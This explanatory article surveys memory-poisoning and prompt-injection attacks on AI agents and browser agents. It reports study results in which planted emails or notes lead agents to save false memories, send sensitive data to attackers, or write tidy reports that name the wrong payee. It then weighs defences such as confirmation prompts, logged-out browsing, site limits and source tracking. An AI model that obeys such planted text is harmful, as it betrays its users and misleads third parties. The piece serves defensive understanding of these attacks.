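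When the agent checked the inbox on its own schedule, the attack succeeded in 87.5% of 56 cases on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and in 71.4% on Claude's agent software with Sonnet 4.6. When the user had asked it to check the inbox, the rates were 75.0% and 48.2%. Simple handwritten attacks never succeeded against either model, so the danger comes from attackers who put considerable effort into an attack or copy someone else's.

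Zhang and colleagues started with 200 false memories and kept only the 108 that changed an agent's behaviour when inserted directly. This selection favours the attacker, because an arbitrary lie would often have no effect even if the agent saved it.

A filter that inspected incoming emails missed about 92% of the attacks. Asking the agent to report what it had checked and done cut the attacks' success rate from 75.0% to 1.8% with GPT-5.4, and from 48.2% to 23.2% with Sonnet 4.6. But GPT-5.4 still saved the false memory in 67.9% of cases. The user found out, but would have had to delete it. Reporting also doesn't help when the agent works unattended, because nobody reads the report.

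Other attacks leave a note that takes effect later. In *Trojan Hippo*, Das, Piet and colleagues (2026) used a single crafted email to plant one that stayed dormant until the user discussed a sensitive topic such as finance. The note was designed to make the agent send the information to the attacker.

In *MemHarmBench*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) also considered victims who never use the agent. A third of the attack objectives in their November test affect people outside the user's organisation, for example by impersonating someone or altering a record. In one example, a note from outside makes an agent save a rule about expense reports. After the note is gone, the agent writes an otherwise normal summary that names the wrong company as the recipient of a payment.

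Across four combinations of agent and model, agents followed a saved rule in 59–76% of later tasks. On average, in 56% of later tasks, they followed the rule, completed the user's task and showed no sign that anything was wrong. These rates leave out cases where the agent never saved the rule, and the first task made saving more likely by asking the agent to adopt a working convention. A user like Ben might not notice the problem, because a complete and tidy report gives him no reason to check who gets the money.

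Vendors can tell their models not to save memories from outside text. Pulipaka and colleagues used software to refine such a warning, which cut the attack's success rate for preference memories to between 0% and 6.2% while still letting models save what users asked them to. When they adapted the attack to the warning, the rate stayed at zero for Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but rose to 15.2% for GPT-5.5 and 64.6% for Kimi K2.6. The warning covers only outside text, so it might not stop the buttons that Microsoft found.

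### What limits on actions can stop

Since models can't reliably recognise planted text, vendors also limit what an agent can do after reading it.

**Confirmation requests** let users stop an action if they notice that it is wrong. If Ben is playing a game and his browser asks whether to copy credentials from GitHub, he will probably refuse. LayerX recommends that agents ask for confirmation before reading from any logged-in account.

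The drawback is that users have to keep answering requests. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite research that found people often miss or ignore older browser warnings and become less careful when requests are frequent. A request also works poorly when a harmful action looks reasonable. Ben would probably approve a payment to the wrong company if it appeared in a convincing expense report.

In a May 2026 study listed by the UW Security and Privacy Research Lab, researchers call conventional permission systems inadequate for agents and train a model to predict what users would allow. The model could save users many clicks, but if it predicts wrongly, it could approve an action that nobody had looked at.

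**Logged-out browsing** keeps an agent out of the user's accounts, so a hostile page can't use it to read Ben's mail or post in his name. Atlas's Agent Mode offers this, but once a user switches to logged-in browsing, that choice persists. A logged-out agent could still research Jane Doe and look for restaurants, but it couldn't check Ben's calendar or send the invitation from his account. It could also reveal anything Ben had included in his request, as the agents in the LoginTrap test did.

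**Site permissions** limit which pages an agent can use together. Brave, Chrome with Gemini and Claude for Chrome let the agent use several tabs only if the user includes them, and Anthropic blocks Claude from some sensitive sites, such as banks. Google has described limiting its agent to sites related to the current task. Roesner and Kohlbrenner say it is unclear how the system decides which sites are related, or whether a malicious page could influence that decision.

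Limits on which sites an agent may visit can stop a hostile page from using the agent to reach the user's bank. They can also block legitimate tasks that involve several sites, and they don't prevent attacks that stay within one permitted site. For example, if a user lets an agent use their mail, an email could still contain an instruction to forward another email.

**Separating reading from acting** gives the strongest protection against stolen data and unwanted purchases. In Firefox AI Mode, the user clicks a button to send the model the page's text, excluding embedded frames. The model can't act on the page, so if it follows a hidden instruction, the result is a bad summary. The University of Washington's account describes Firefox as the least risky browser in the study and the most limited. With Firefox, Ben would have to send the email and book the restaurant himself.

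None of these limits would stop a false statement about Jane Doe from appearing in an answer, and neither would a fixed plan. The agent can read about her without using Ben's accounts, the sites he permits may include an ordinary blog, and there is no action for him to confirm. If Ben then decides not to write to her, restrictions on the agent don't apply because the decision is his.

Limits on memory could at least keep the statement from lasting. Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommend that browsers record where every piece of information came from. If Ben's agent had saved the blog's name and date with its note, he could check the source a month later, and the agent could give an anonymous accusation less weight. The agent could also ask Ben before saving any claim about another person, though this would give him one more question to answer.
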